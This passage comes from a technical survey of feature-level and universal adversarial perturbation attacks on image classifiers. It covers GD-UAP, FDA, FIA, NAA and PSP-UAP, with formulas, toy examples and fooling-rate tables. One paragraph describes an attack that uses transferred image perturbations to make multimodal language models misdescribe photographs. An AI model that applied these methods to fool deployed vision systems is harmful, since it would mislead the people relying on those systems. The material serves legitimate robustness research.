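The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector of the matrix. Khrulkov and Oseledets use p = ∞, which matches the usual limit on pixels, and q = 10, which gives most weight to the units that change most. Doubling δ doubles the loss, so they solve for a δ of size 1 and multiply it by 10. Reversing the sign of δ leaves the loss unchanged.

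For a universal perturbation they sum ‖J(x)δ‖_q^q over a batch of 64 images, which is the same as stacking the 64 Jacobians into one tall matrix. At the first pooling layer of VGG-19 that matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The attack never builds it. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by J or by its transpose Jᵀ without storing either, and the power method needs nothing more. For p = ∞, each round of the method computes

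δ ← sign(Jᵀ ψ(Jδ)), with ψ(y) = sign(y)·|y|^(q−1).

Here Jδ is the predicted change in each unit, ψ amplifies the largest changes, and Jᵀ maps the result back to the pixels. The sign function then changes each pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Each round is therefore a full-size signed gradient step on the linearised loss, and about 60 rounds were enough.

The resulting patterns resemble images that other researchers had synthesised to excite edge-detecting units in GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbation makes the early layers detect many false edges. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later developed a sparse version of the method.

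### Suppressing the features behind the prediction

The losses described so far treat all units alike. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack in *FDA*, which lowers the activations of units that support the current prediction and raises the others. They had found that attacks on the output leave much of the original picture recoverable from the network's internal features. An image reconstructed from the deep features of a PGD-attacked photograph still looked much like the clean photograph, although the label had changed.

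The attack has to decide which units support the prediction, and it does so without using the label. In a convolutional layer, every position (h, w) in the picture has one activation per channel, that is, per filter. The attacker averages these over the channels to obtain the spatial mean C(h, w) for the clean image. Units above the mean form the support set S, and the rest are assumed to work against the prediction. The attacker then maximises

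log ‖activations of x + δ outside S‖₂ − log ‖activations of x + δ inside S‖₂.

Each position has its own threshold, so even a region with weak responses contributes some units to the support set. Ganeshan and colleagues also tried thresholds such as the median and the interquartile mean, and found that the spatial mean worked best. They acknowledge that a high activation does not always support the prediction, but treat the rule as a usable approximation.

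### Four losses on a four-unit layer

A small example shows how much these losses differ. Suppose a layer has four channels at a single position, and a clean photograph of a dog produces the activations (6, 4, 1, 1). Their mean is 3, so the support set consists of the first two units. The attacker can choose among four perturbations of the permitted size, each of which changes the layer differently. To compare all the losses on the same input, the table uses the versions of the mean and the norm that take x + δ.

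| Effect of the perturbation | Activations | Mean | L2 norm | Distance from clean | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | (6, 4, 1, 1) | 3.00 | 7.35 | 0 | −1.63 |
| Raises all units | (7, 5, 2, 2) | 4.00 | 9.06 | 2 | −1.11 |
| Raises the strongest unit | (9, 4, 1, 1) | 3.75 | 9.95 | 3 | −1.94 |
| Silences most of the strongest unit | (1, 4, 1, 1) | 1.75 | 4.36 | 5 | −1.07 |
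| Lowers strong units, raises weak ones | (4, 2, 3, 3) | 3.00 | 6.16 | 4 | −0.05 |

Each loss leads to a different perturbation. Fast Feature Fool's mean activation is highest when all units rise, while GD-UAP's norm rewards a large increase in the strongest unit. The distance loss is greatest when that unit drops almost to zero, which would lower both the mean and the norm. The Feature Disruptive Attack's loss rewards swapping strong and weak activations, which leaves the mean unchanged.

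At the clean image, the gradient of the L2 norm pushes the four units up with forces of 0.82, 0.54, 0.14 and 0.14. The Feature Disruptive Attack pushes the two strong units down with forces of only 0.12 and 0.08, and each weak unit up with a force of 0.5. This imbalance comes from the logarithm, because the same absolute change in activation changes the logarithm more for a group whose activations are small. In this example, the attack mainly adds false features at first and removes the real ones only later.

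### Moving activations towards another image's

An attacker who wants a particular wrong class can give the activations a destination. The Activation Attack, which Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues describe in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, takes a picture x_t of the target class and minimises

‖a(x + δ) − a(x_t)‖₂.

Sabour and colleagues had earlier shown that an image of one class can be altered to come very close to an image of another class in feature space while looking unchanged to a person. Their optimiser was slow, and the resulting images transferred poorly as targeted attacks. The Activation Attack uses ten signed gradient steps with momentum, so each step also includes the gradients of earlier steps.

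For each source image, Inkawhich and colleagues pick a random target class. From a small library of pictures (100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet), they choose the picture of that class whose activations are furthest from the source's. The loss has no term for the class, so the attack succeeds only if a small change to the pixels moves the activations far enough to enter the region that the later layers assign to the target class. The attack works on another network only if that network has learned similar features and arranges the classes in similar directions.

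A single image also represents its class only roughly. Gu and colleagues note that the attack is sensitive to the choice of target image and hard to scale to large models and datasets. A later method from the same line of work trains a small auxiliary network to estimate the probability of the target class from the activations, and the attacker uses that estimate instead of the distance. This removes the dependence on one image, but it is close to applying a confidence objective at an intermediate layer.

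### Weighting units by their importance to the label

A layer contains features that promote the correct label and features that suppress it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) objects that maximising the distance destroys both kinds, although the attacker would benefit from strengthening the features that suppress the correct label. The Feature Disruptive Attack distinguishes the two kinds, but only by whether a unit's activation is above or below the mean, and it ignores how much each unit matters.

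The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, gives unit j the weight

wⱼ = ∂z_c/∂aⱼ,

the rate at which the logit of the true label rises with that unit's activation. The attacker averages these gradients over many copies of the clean image with random pixels removed, rescales them, and then minimises

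Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ(x + δ).

The attack lowers the activation of units with positive weights and raises the activation of units with negative weights. The masked copies keep the object's overall shape but differ in detail. Averaging the gradients over these copies is meant to preserve the gradients that belong to the object and cancel those specific to one network.

This loss is closely related to lowering the logit z_c itself. To first order, a shift in the activations changes the logit by

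z_c(x + δ) − z_c(x) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ (aⱼ(x + δ) − aⱼ(x)).

Since the clean activations are constant, minimising FIA's loss minimises this estimate, apart from the averaging and rescaling. FIA therefore largely optimises label confidence, although its loss is defined on activations. The main difference from a true logit attack is that FIA computes the weights once, on the clean image, whereas a logit attack recomputes them at every step.

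Zhang and colleagues keep the idea but object to the gradient, which can be zero even when the output depends entirely on the unit. Suppose an output F equals a unit's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the clean image sets the activation to 2. The gradient there is zero, so FIA would give the unit no weight unless the masked copies brought its activation below 1. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) averages the gradient along a straight line from a black image x′ to the clean image x. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in activation, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the output.

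In general, the attributions of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images. Computing them exactly would take nearly a million gradient calculations for each point on the line. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the gradients of the earlier and later parts of the network are uncorrelated along the line. The attribution then simplifies to

Aⱼ ≈ (aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x′)) · (average of ∂F/∂aⱼ along the line),

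which needs one gradient calculation per point. During the attack, x + δ takes the place of x in the first factor while the average gradient stays fixed, and the attacker minimises the sum. A parameter γ sets the balance between units with positive and negative attributions. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, replace the straight line with a non-linear adversarial path to improve the estimates.

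NAT addresses uneven treatment of units without using a label in its loss. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined an attack that trains a generator to maximise the squared feature distance over a whole layer of VGG-16. Of the layer's 512 channels, 424 (83 per cent) remained largely unaffected. The channels that changed most all responded to similar circular textures. A squared distance encourages this concentration: moving one unit by 4 adds 16 to the loss, but moving four units by 1 each adds only 4. NAT therefore trains a separate generator for each channel j and maximises

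‖aʲ(x + δ) − aʲ(x)‖²,

where aʲ contains the activations of that channel at all positions. Nakka and Alahi train all 512 generators briefly, on about 3 per cent of the ImageNet training set, and fully train only the 40 that fool a test network most often. Predicted labels thus enter through the selection of channels.

### Why moved features change the label

Apart from the weighted losses and TAP's cross-entropy term, nothing in these formulas asks for a new label. Mopuri and colleagues investigated why one appears anyway. For several layers of VGG-16, they measured the relative shift

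‖a(x + δ) − a(x)‖₂ / ‖a(x)‖₂,

and found that it increased steadily with depth. Each layer receives input that earlier layers have already distorted and distorts it further, so a change that is small in the pixels can be large by the time it reaches the classifier. The table compares the shift at the input to VGG-16's final layer, averaged over 1,000 images, with the fooling rate on the full validation set.

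| Perturbation | Relative shift at the classifier's input | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62 |
| GD-UAP, no data | 0.867 | 45.47 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 1.142 | 63.08 |
| GD-UAP, real images | 3.169 | 77.77 |

A shift of 3.169 means that the perturbation's contribution is more than three times as long as the original feature vector, so the classifier receives mostly perturbation. The fooling rate rises with the shift, but not in proportion. The shift almost triples between the range prior and real images, while the fooling rate gains 15 points. The fooling rate for random noise is puzzling, because a shift of 0.06 per cent should almost never change a label. The other three perturbations were all made with the same loss on the same network. Their results are consistent with larger shifts causing more errors, but better information about the data could also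 have increased the shift and the fooling rate independently.

A network designed to limit such amplification provides a further test. Mopuri and colleagues attacked a hybrid network whose first layers are scattering transforms, fixed filters whose output never changes by more than their input does. Perturbations made on VGG-13 or ResNet-18 changed 25 to 39 per cent of the hybrid's labels. The same perturbations changed 35 to 61 per cent of labels when those made on one of these two networks were used against the other. The hybrid's rate was lower in every comparison, but it also differs from VGG-13 and ResNet-18 in other ways, so amplification may explain only part of the gap.

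The data-free version of GD-UAP maximises ‖a(δ)‖, the response to the perturbation alone, but the damage to a real image depends on ‖a(x + δ) − a(x)‖. The two would be roughly equal if the network added the responses, so that a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + a(δ). Mopuri and colleagues compared the two quantities at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 during the optimisation and found that they were strongly correlated but not close to equal. They conclude that the attack exploits this correlation and does not depend on local linearity.

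For example, if an image gives a ReLU unit an input of −5 and the perturbation adds 3, the unit outputs 3 for the perturbation alone but stays at zero on the perturbed image. The finding doesn't rule out the linearisation of Khrulkov and Oseledets, who take the Jacobian at real images. Their approximation only needs the network to be nearly linear close to each image, whereas adding a(x) and a(δ) assumes linearity all the way from the image to an almost blank input.

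### Why a large shift may not be enough

The final layer of VGG-16 computes each logit as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Let w_c and w_k be the weight vectors of the current label c and a rival class k, and let Δ be the shift in the inputs. The rival overtakes the label when

(w_k − w_c) · Δ > z_c − z_k,

where the logits on the right are those of the clean image. As in DeepFool's distance formula, a shift shorter than (z_c − z_k)/‖w_k − w_c‖ cannot put k ahead. Beyond that length, the direction decides. If all inputs to the final layer double, the relative shift is 1, but apart from the biases every logit doubles too and the label stays the same. Among this layer's 4,096 inputs, as among the pixels, a random shift is almost perpendicular to the path to any given boundary. A thousand classes offer many boundaries to cross, which improves the odds, but a loss that measures only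 the size of the shift doesn't aim at any of them.

Suppose one network uses the four-unit layer to compute "dog" as a₁ + a₂ and "wolf" as 2a₃ + 2a₄, while another computes "dog" as a₂ + 3a₄ and "wolf" as a₁. Both label the clean image "dog".

| Effect of the perturbation | Distance from clean | Dog and wolf scores, first network | Dog and wolf scores, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0 | 10 and 4 | 7 and 6 |
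| Raises all units | 2 | 12 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| Raises the strongest unit | 3 | 13 and 4 | 7 and 9 |
| Silences most of the strongest unit | 5 | 5 and 4 | 7 and 1 |
| Lowers strong units, raises weak ones | 4 | 6 and 12 | 11 and 4 |

The largest shift fools neither network. The Feature Disruptive Attack's choice fools only the first network, where strong activations support the label, and GD-UAP's choice fools only the second, where they don't. FIA's weights would not guarantee success either, because FIA, like the plain logit loss, does not account for the rival label's score. On the first network the weights are proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0), so FIA would silence the strongest unit, which would reduce the "dog" score to 5 but leave it ahead of "wolf".

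Experiments also show a gap between disturbing activations and changing labels. Zhou and colleagues claim only that a large feature distance will cause errors "with high probability". In VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained a singular value of 785 at the second pooling layer, and the corresponding perturbation fooled the network on 60 per cent of images. At the next layer the singular value rose to 1,275 but the fooling rate fell to 33 per cent. Two layers further on, the singular value was 3,064 and the fooling rate 52 per cent. Singular values are not strictly comparable between layers, which differ in their number of units and typical activations. But the same layers in VGG-16 had singular values 1.5 to 2 times as large as in VGG-19, and its best fooling rate was lower, at 52 per cent. ResNet-50 better fits the expectation that larger singular values bring higher fooling rates, with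 much smaller singular values and a best rate of 44 per cent.

Khrulkov and Oseledets also found that in some cases an activation attack left the label unchanged but sharply reduced its probability. Zhang and colleagues compared plain feature distance with a momentum attack on cross-entropy when the attacker has full access to the network. On Inception-v3, feature distance caused errors on 90.9 per cent of images and cross-entropy on all of them. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the rates were 77.3 and 99.2 per cent.

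## How are the losses of several layers combined?

An activation loss scores a single layer, but VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and an attacker usually tries to disturb several of them with the same perturbation. The attacker needs a rule for combining the layers' scores into one number. The limit on pixel changes prevents the attacker from maximizing the change in every layer at once, so the rule determines which layers change most.

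### Products and sums

In GD-UAP, Mopuri and colleagues multiply the scores. Let lᵢ(δ) be the activations of layer i when the network receives only the perturbation, and let i run over the K layers in the loss. The attacker minimises

−log ∏ᵢ ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂ = −Σᵢ log ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂.

The two sides are equal because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. By the chain rule, the attacker moves the pixels in the direction

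Σᵢ ∇‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂ / ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂.

This formula divides each layer's gradient by that layer's norm, so it measures the relative growth of each norm. A plain sum of norms has the gradient Σᵢ ∇‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂, which measures absolute growth.

Suppose one layer has a norm of 1,000 and another a norm of 10, and the attacker can choose between two small changes to the perturbation:

| Change to the perturbation | First layer's norm | Second layer's norm | Gain in the sum | Gain in the log-product |
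|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | – | – |
| A | 1,010 | 10 | 10 | 0.010 |
| B | 1,000 | 15 | 5 | 0.405 |

Change A increases the sum more than change B does, although it raises the first layer's norm by only 1 per cent. Change B increases the log-product 40 times as much as change A does. The log-product also has diminishing returns, since raising the second norm by another 5, from 15 to 20, would add only 0.288.

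The scale of a layer can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves every prediction the same. Under the sum, the gradient of the rescaled layer's loss becomes 100 times as large, so two networks that classify every image identically can produce different perturbations. Under the log-product, the gradient stays the same because the rescaling only adds log 100 to the objective.

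Maximising the product itself would give the same best perturbation, since the logarithm rises whenever the product does. Mopuri and colleagues use the logarithm to avoid extreme values close to zero. Large products would also be a problem, because thirteen norms of 1,000 multiply to 10³⁹, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

Mopuri and Garg had already used the log-product in Fast Feature Fool, with mean activations in place of norms. Both papers state that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum, but neither gives fooling rates for the comparison. The log-product can rise even when one layer's norm falls, so Mopuri and Garg overstate its effect when they explain the advantage by arguing that it forces activations at all layers to increase. For example, if the first norm doubles while the second falls from 10 to 9, the log-product rises by 0.693 − 0.105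 = 0.588. The product does prevent any layer's norm from falling to zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as a norm approaches zero. A sum would fall by only 10 if the second norm in the example dropped from 10 to zero.

### The mean or the norm inside the product

With real images, the L2 norm beat the mean activation on all three networks that Mopuri and colleagues tried, probably because the norm concentrates on strong units. The logarithm doesn't change this, because it rescales each layer's gradient as a whole.

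Without images, the results are mixed. GD-UAP's fooling rates are 2 to 4 points higher than Fast Feature Fool's on CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, but lower on VGG-16 (45.47 against 47.10 per cent) and VGG-19 (40.68 against 43.62). The runs also rescale the perturbation differently during the search, so they do not isolate the effect of the norm. When Mopuri and Garg started from a perturbation made for VGG-F instead of random noise, fooling rates on three deeper networks rose by 2.3 to 2.5 points. A difference of one or two points between losses could therefore be due to how the search was run.

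### Ratios

The Feature Disruptive Attack also adds up logarithms, but of ratios. At each layer, Ganeshan and colleagues compare the activations outside the support set, Oᵢ, with those inside it, Sᵢ, and maximise

Σᵢ (log ‖Oᵢ‖₂ − log ‖Sᵢ‖₂) = log ∏ᵢ (‖Oᵢ‖₂ / ‖Sᵢ‖₂).

The sum runs over every non-linearity in the network. Each layer contributes the log of the ratio of its two norms, so rescaling a layer, which multiplies both norms by the same factor, does not change its contribution. A layer with norms of 200 and 1,000 and a layer with norms of 2 and 10 both contribute log 0.2 = −1.61. In either layer, a 10 per cent rise in the first norm adds 0.095.

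The ratio also prevents a perturbation from improving the loss just by scaling up all the activations in a layer. Doubling them improves GD-UAP's loss by log 2, or 0.69, without changing their pattern, but it doesn't change the log-ratio.

*TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a different ratio in a data-free universal attack. According to Lee and colleagues, it increases the ratio of positive to negative activations in the shallow convolutional layers. Negative values exist only before the ReLU, so the ratio contains information that a loss computed after the ReLU lacks. For example, if a unit's input rises from −5 to −0.1, its output stays at zero and GD-UAP's loss for that layer doesn't change. In TRM-UAP, the same rise shrinks the negative side of the ratio, so the objective favors perturbations that bring inactive units closer to firing.

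### Weighting the inputs

PSP-UAP, the data-free attack of Lee and colleagues, returns to the logarithm of the norm but also weights the inputs. Its loss is

−Σₙ Σᵢ log(wₙ ‖lᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂).

Each xₙ is a crop from a mixture of random noise and the current perturbation, enlarged to full size. T is a random rotation, rescaling or shuffling of blocks. The attacker uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the perturbation changes the network's output probabilities, and sets the weight wₙ to the inverse of this divergence, so an input on which the perturbation has little effect gets a large weight. This activation attack therefore uses the output probabilities only to weight the inputs.

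The printed formula would not have this effect. Since log(wₙ‖lᵢ‖) = log wₙ + log ‖lᵢ‖, a fixed weight adds a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged. If the attacker differentiates through the weight, lowering the loss raises wₙ and reduces the divergence, which makes the perturbation less effective on that input. Placing the weight in front of the logarithm, as wₙ log ‖lᵢ‖, would give hard inputs more influence.

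Lee and colleagues found that the weights raised fooling rates for perturbations made on ResNet-152, so their code may apply the weights differently from the formula. For perturbations made on VGG-19 and Inception-v3, however, adding only the weights lowered the fooling rate on several of the networks they tested.

### Sums of comparable scores, with and without an output loss

A plain sum causes less trouble when every term already has a similar scale. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, use such a sum to extend the Feature Distribution Attack. This targeted attack succeeded the Activation Attack and uses auxiliary networks to estimate the probability of the target class t. The attacker maximises

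Σᵢ λᵢ [ P(t | lᵢ(x + δ)) + η ‖lᵢ(x + δ) − lᵢ(x)‖₂ / ‖lᵢ(x)‖₂ ].

The first term is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. The second term is the relative shift in the activations, which does not depend on the layer's scale. The layer weights λᵢ sum to 1, and Inkawhich and colleagues set them all equal. A second version of the attack subtracts the cross-entropy of the target class at the network's output, which adds a confidence objective to the activation objective.

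The experiments used one to five layers, with and without the cross-entropy term, and a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255. The table gives results on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation for perturbations made on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Each result is an average over 75,000 attacks, with five random target classes for each of 15,000 photographs that both networks classify correctly.

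| Layers in the loss | Cross-entropy term | Made on ResNet-50: error rate (%) | Made on ResNet-50: target class reached (%) | Made on DenseNet-121: error rate (%) | Made on DenseNet-121: target class reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 86.6 | 13.6 | 90.6 | 20.6 |
| 2 | No | 91.5 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 26.3 |
| 4 | No | 92.4 | 30.7 | 92.4 | 42.6 |
| 1 | Yes | 80.9 | 24.9 | 87.8 | 32.7 |
| 2 | Yes | 86.8 | 37.2 | 92.5 | 40.5 |
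| 4 | Yes | 88.2 | 42.8 | 90.9 | 46.2 |

Without a cross-entropy term, using four layers instead of one roughly doubles the rate at which the attack reaches the target class. However, which layers are used matters more than how many. On DenseNet-121, adding a third layer left the rate at 26 per cent, and adding a fourth raised it to 42.6 per cent. A fifth layer added less than two percentage points.

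The cross-entropy term helps the attack reach the target class in every comparison, but it also lowers the overall error rate. Inkawhich and colleagues traced the first effect through the layers of ResNet-50. Without the term, the estimated probability of the target class was high in the middle of the network but dropped sharply in the last few layers. Adding the term kept it higher to the end. They do not explain the drop in errors, but pushing the output towards one class may use up part of the limited pixel change that would otherwise have disturbed the features more.

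The cross-entropy term can also make the attack less successful when the two networks have learned different classes. In one test, the attacker made perturbations on a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and used them against a DenseNet-121 that distinguishes only 15 broad classes. Using five layers instead of one raised the rate of reaching the target class from 21.0 to 45.5 per cent, but adding cross-entropy to the five layers lowered it to 36.3 per cent. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the class boundaries of the two networks differ too much for the output of one to guide an attack on the other. When both networks had 15 classes, ten of them in common, the term helped slightly, even though the networks shared no training images.

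Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*, add a cross-entropy term for a different reason. They attack networks that classify hyperspectral images, which record dozens or hundreds of wavelength bands for each pixel. Their main loss is a feature distance at one layer, which they argue can miss what determines the label because pooling discards information and some intermediate features have little to do with the true class.

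The cross-entropy has a weight of 0.03. This weight alone is a poor measure of the term's influence, because the feature distance depends on the scale of the layer. If all the activations in that layer doubled, the distance would roughly double too, and the cross-entropy would have about half as much influence relative to it at the same weight.

### Choosing the layers

The log-product gives every layer in the loss the same weight, so the choice of layers determines how much weight each part of the network gets. For example, VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five stages separated by pooling, with two, two, three, three and three layers. A loss that includes all 13 layers takes nine of its terms from the last three stages.

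Mopuri and colleagues leave out the fully connected layers at the end of the network. They reason that the convolutional layers extract the features and the fully connected layers only classify them, and they found that attacking the convolutional layers alone worked better than attacking all layers. For GoogLeNet and ResNet, they use the output of each inception or residual block, along with any convolutional layers outside the blocks. In ResNet-152 this reduces the loss from about 150 terms to 51. They report that the resulting perturbations take less computation and fool the network about as often as those made with all the intermediate layers. Mopuri and Garg justify using block outputs in GoogLeNet on the grounds that an inception block joins the outputs of its parallel filters, so a loss on the joined output already covers the convolutional layers that feed into it. Neither paper gives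 figures for these comparisons.

Later attacks are more selective about which layers they use. TRM-UAP keeps only shallow layers, and PSP-UAP uses some of the convolutional layers, in a proportion that Lee and colleagues set separately for each network. For the hyperspectral attack, Liu, Zhu and colleagues considered four depths in both ResNet-18 and VGG-11 and chose the third in each. All three attacks favour layers before the end of the network, but the depth differs.

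Inkawhich and colleagues choose the layers by adding one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improves the attack on held-out images. The search needs a second network as the target, but the attacker can use one of their own. Inkawhich and colleagues report that the best layer of the source network does not depend on the target, so they ran the search once for each source network and reused the result against all the other targets. VGG-16, in the table above, was not used in the search, so its results are a fair test of this approach.

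Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, select layers by comparing gradients. They attack multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, and alter a photograph so that the model describes it as a different, chosen picture. They have no access to the target models, so they optimise the perturbation on five smaller image networks. The selection works as follows:

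1. The attacker defines a main loss, which measures how far the final-layer features of the altered photograph are from those of the chosen picture, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. For each intermediate layer, the attacker computes the gradient of a similar loss at that layer.
3. The attacker ranks the layers by the cosine between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means that both losses push the pixels in the same direction, and a negative cosine means that they work against each other.
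4. The attacker keeps the layers ranked first, third and fifth, and adds a weighted sum of their losses to the main loss.

Skipping ranks is meant to avoid choosing adjacent layers that carry much the same information. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it worked better than taking the top three layers.

On 100 pairs of images and five target models, the full attack succeeded in 81.4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 62.8 per cent without the layer selection. If the second figure comes from an attack that used no intermediate layers, the gap measures the benefit of using such layers at all and is weaker evidence for the benefit of ranking them by gradient.

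This rule is also in some tension with the reasoning of Inkawhich and colleagues. A layer whose gradient exactly matches that of the output would add no new direction to the attack, and they added cross-entropy because the class probabilities at the best layer for transfer correlated only weakly with those at the output. But the two groups attacked different kinds of model and measured agreement differently, so their results do not show whether an attacker should prefer layers that agree with the output.

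### Saturation and rescaling

GD-UAP's loss, like Fast Feature Fool's, has no minimum, so the gradient can keep pushing pixels towards the limit of 10, where the attacker clips them. Mopuri and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1, so a pixel pushed steadily in one direction moves by about 0.1 per iteration and gets from 0 to the limit in only about 100 iterations. After that, further pushes in the same direction have no effect.

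The remedy is to halve the whole perturbation, which brings its values back to between −5 and 5. For example, pixel values of 10, −10 and 4 become 5, −5 and 2. Halving preserves the pattern and lets every pixel's value increase or decrease again.

Mopuri and Garg halved the perturbation every 300 iterations. Mopuri and colleagues point out that this is wasteful, particularly late in the search, when 300 iterations may not be enough for the perturbation to reach the limit again before it is halved. GD-UAP therefore tracks the share of pixels at the limit and halves the perturbation only when that share rises by less than 0.001 per cent from one iteration to the next. Mopuri and colleagues report that this consistently improved the search, but do not compare fooling rates with and without it.

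Halving the perturbation temporarily worsens the loss, so the loss is a poor guide to when to stop the attack. GD-UAP instead measures the fooling rate on its 1,000 unrelated images every 200 or 400 iterations, stops when the rate falls below all of its recent values, and returns the best of the recent perturbations. PSP-UAP uses the same 0.001 per cent threshold for saturation and also stops the search after at most 10,000 iterations.

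## Which objective fools more when the attacker has no images?

An attacker can have a network's weights but not its training images. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (Nayak, Mopuri et al., 2021) gives the example of DeepFace, a face-recognition network that Facebook trained on four million confidential photographs.

A confidence loss such as the fooling loss −log(1 − p_c) needs a class c, which the attacker normally gets by showing the network an image. An attacker without images could use the network's label for a blank image instead. Suppose the network labels a plain grey square "envelope". A perturbation that changes this label to "spider web" with high confidence brings the loss close to zero, which leaves the search little to improve. But the perturbation has only crossed the boundary of "envelope" near a grey square, and the boundary between "dog" and "wolf" near a photograph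 of a dog may lie in a different direction.

An activation loss does not require a class label. The attacker can compute the norm of a layer's activations for any input, including the perturbation alone, and can keep increasing that norm after the network stops assigning the blank image its original label.

### A test on GoogLeNet

Mopuri and colleagues tested whether the original universal algorithm, which pushes images across class boundaries, could work without photographs. They ran it on GoogLeNet with three kinds of input and compared it with GD-UAP. For the range prior, they drew one large sample of Gaussian noise, with 99.9 per cent of its values between 0 and 255. They used random crops of this sample as input, with some blurring and rotation.

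| Input during the optimisation | GD-UAP: fooling rate (%) | Original universal algorithm: fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.62 | did not converge |
| Range prior | 71.44 | 10.56 |
| Real images | 83.54 | 78.5 |

With the range prior, the original algorithm does barely better than unoptimised noise, which fools GoogLeNet on 10.29 per cent of images. The same prior raises GD-UAP's fooling rate by almost 13 percentage points. Without the prior, GD-UAP optimises the network's response to inputs between −10 and 10, but in an attack the perturbation is added to an image with values of up to 255. With the prior, GD-UAP finds a perturbation that still raises activations when added to large input values.

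The test compares the two algorithms fairly, but it is weak evidence about which objective is better. The original algorithm stops working on an input as soon as the network's label for it changes. A network responds similarly to different crops of Gaussian noise, so one short step may change most of their labels and leave the algorithm few inputs to work on. A loss that keeps rewarding progress after the label changes might fool the network more often using the same noise.

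### Rates on six ImageNet networks

The next table compares the fooling rates of GD-UAP, Fast Feature Fool (the earlier attack by Mopuri and Garg), and the original universal attack. The attacker made each perturbation on the network being attacked.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool, no data | GD-UAP, no data | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, real images | Original universal attack, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
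| CaffeNet | 80.92 | 84.88 | 87.02 | 91.54 | 93.1 |
| VGG-F | 81.59 | 85.96 | 91.81 | 92.64 | 93.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.5 |
| VGG-16 | 47.10 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.77 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 43.62 | 40.68 | 64.67 | 75.51 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-152 | – | 29.78 | 37.3 | 66.68 | 84.0 |

Without any data, GD-UAP fools every network at least three times as often as random noise does. The range prior adds 12 points on average, and real images add 24.

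The perturbations also fool networks other than the one the attacker used. With the range prior, GD-UAP's mean fooling rate is 69.24 per cent in the white-box case and 45.13 per cent when the attacker applies the perturbation to one of the other five networks. In transfers between the first five networks in the table, GD-UAP averages 50.2 per cent, while Fast Feature Fool, which had no range prior, averaged 41.31 per cent.

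### Why the rate falls on deeper networks

Without data, GD-UAP's fooling rate drops from 84.88 per cent on CaffeNet to 45.47 on VGG-16 and 29.78 on ResNet-152. On ResNet-152, the search misses stronger perturbations that exist within the size limit, so its low rate doesn't appear to come from the newer network being more robust. The original attack fools ResNet-152 on 84 per cent of images under the same limit. GD-UAP perturbations made on the small VGG-F and on CaffeNet fool it on 40.72 and 38.57 per cent of images, compared with 37.3 per cent for the perturbation made on ResNet-152 itself.

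The lack of real images is part of the problem. Using them with the same loss raises the fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 29.78 to 66.68 per cent, which closes about two thirds of the gap to the original attack. The range prior closes only 14 per cent of that gap, compared with more than half on VGG-16 and VGG-19. Noise with the right range seems to be a much poorer substitute for real images in a very deep network than in the VGG networks.

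The choice of layers also matters. Liu and colleagues varied the share of layers, counted from the shallowest, in the loss of their attack, TRM-UAP. The attack usually worked best with some layers left out, especially in deep networks. For the term that raises positive activations, they kept all the layers of AlexNet, 80 per cent for VGG-16 and VGG-19, 60 per cent for GoogLeNet and 30 per cent for ResNet-152. They argue that shallow layers respond to generic patterns, which occur in any image, while deep layers respond to specific content. Much of a loss over all the layers of a deep network therefore targets features that a data-free perturbation cannot usefully excite.

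Depth alone doesn't determine the right share of layers to keep, however. When Lee and colleagues tuned their attack, PSP-UAP, they kept 65 per cent of the layers of ResNet-152 and 90 per cent of those of DenseNet-121, although both networks are very deep. They kept 20 per cent for the shallower Inception-v3.

Some of the fall may also be an artefact of the implementation. Liu and colleagues re-ran GD-UAP in PyTorch with the same set-up as their own attack and obtained very different rates:

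| Network | GD-UAP, original rate with range prior (%) | GD-UAP, re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet / AlexNet | 87.02 | 85.24 |
| VGG-16 | 63.08 | 90.01 |
| VGG-19 | 64.67 | 87.34 |
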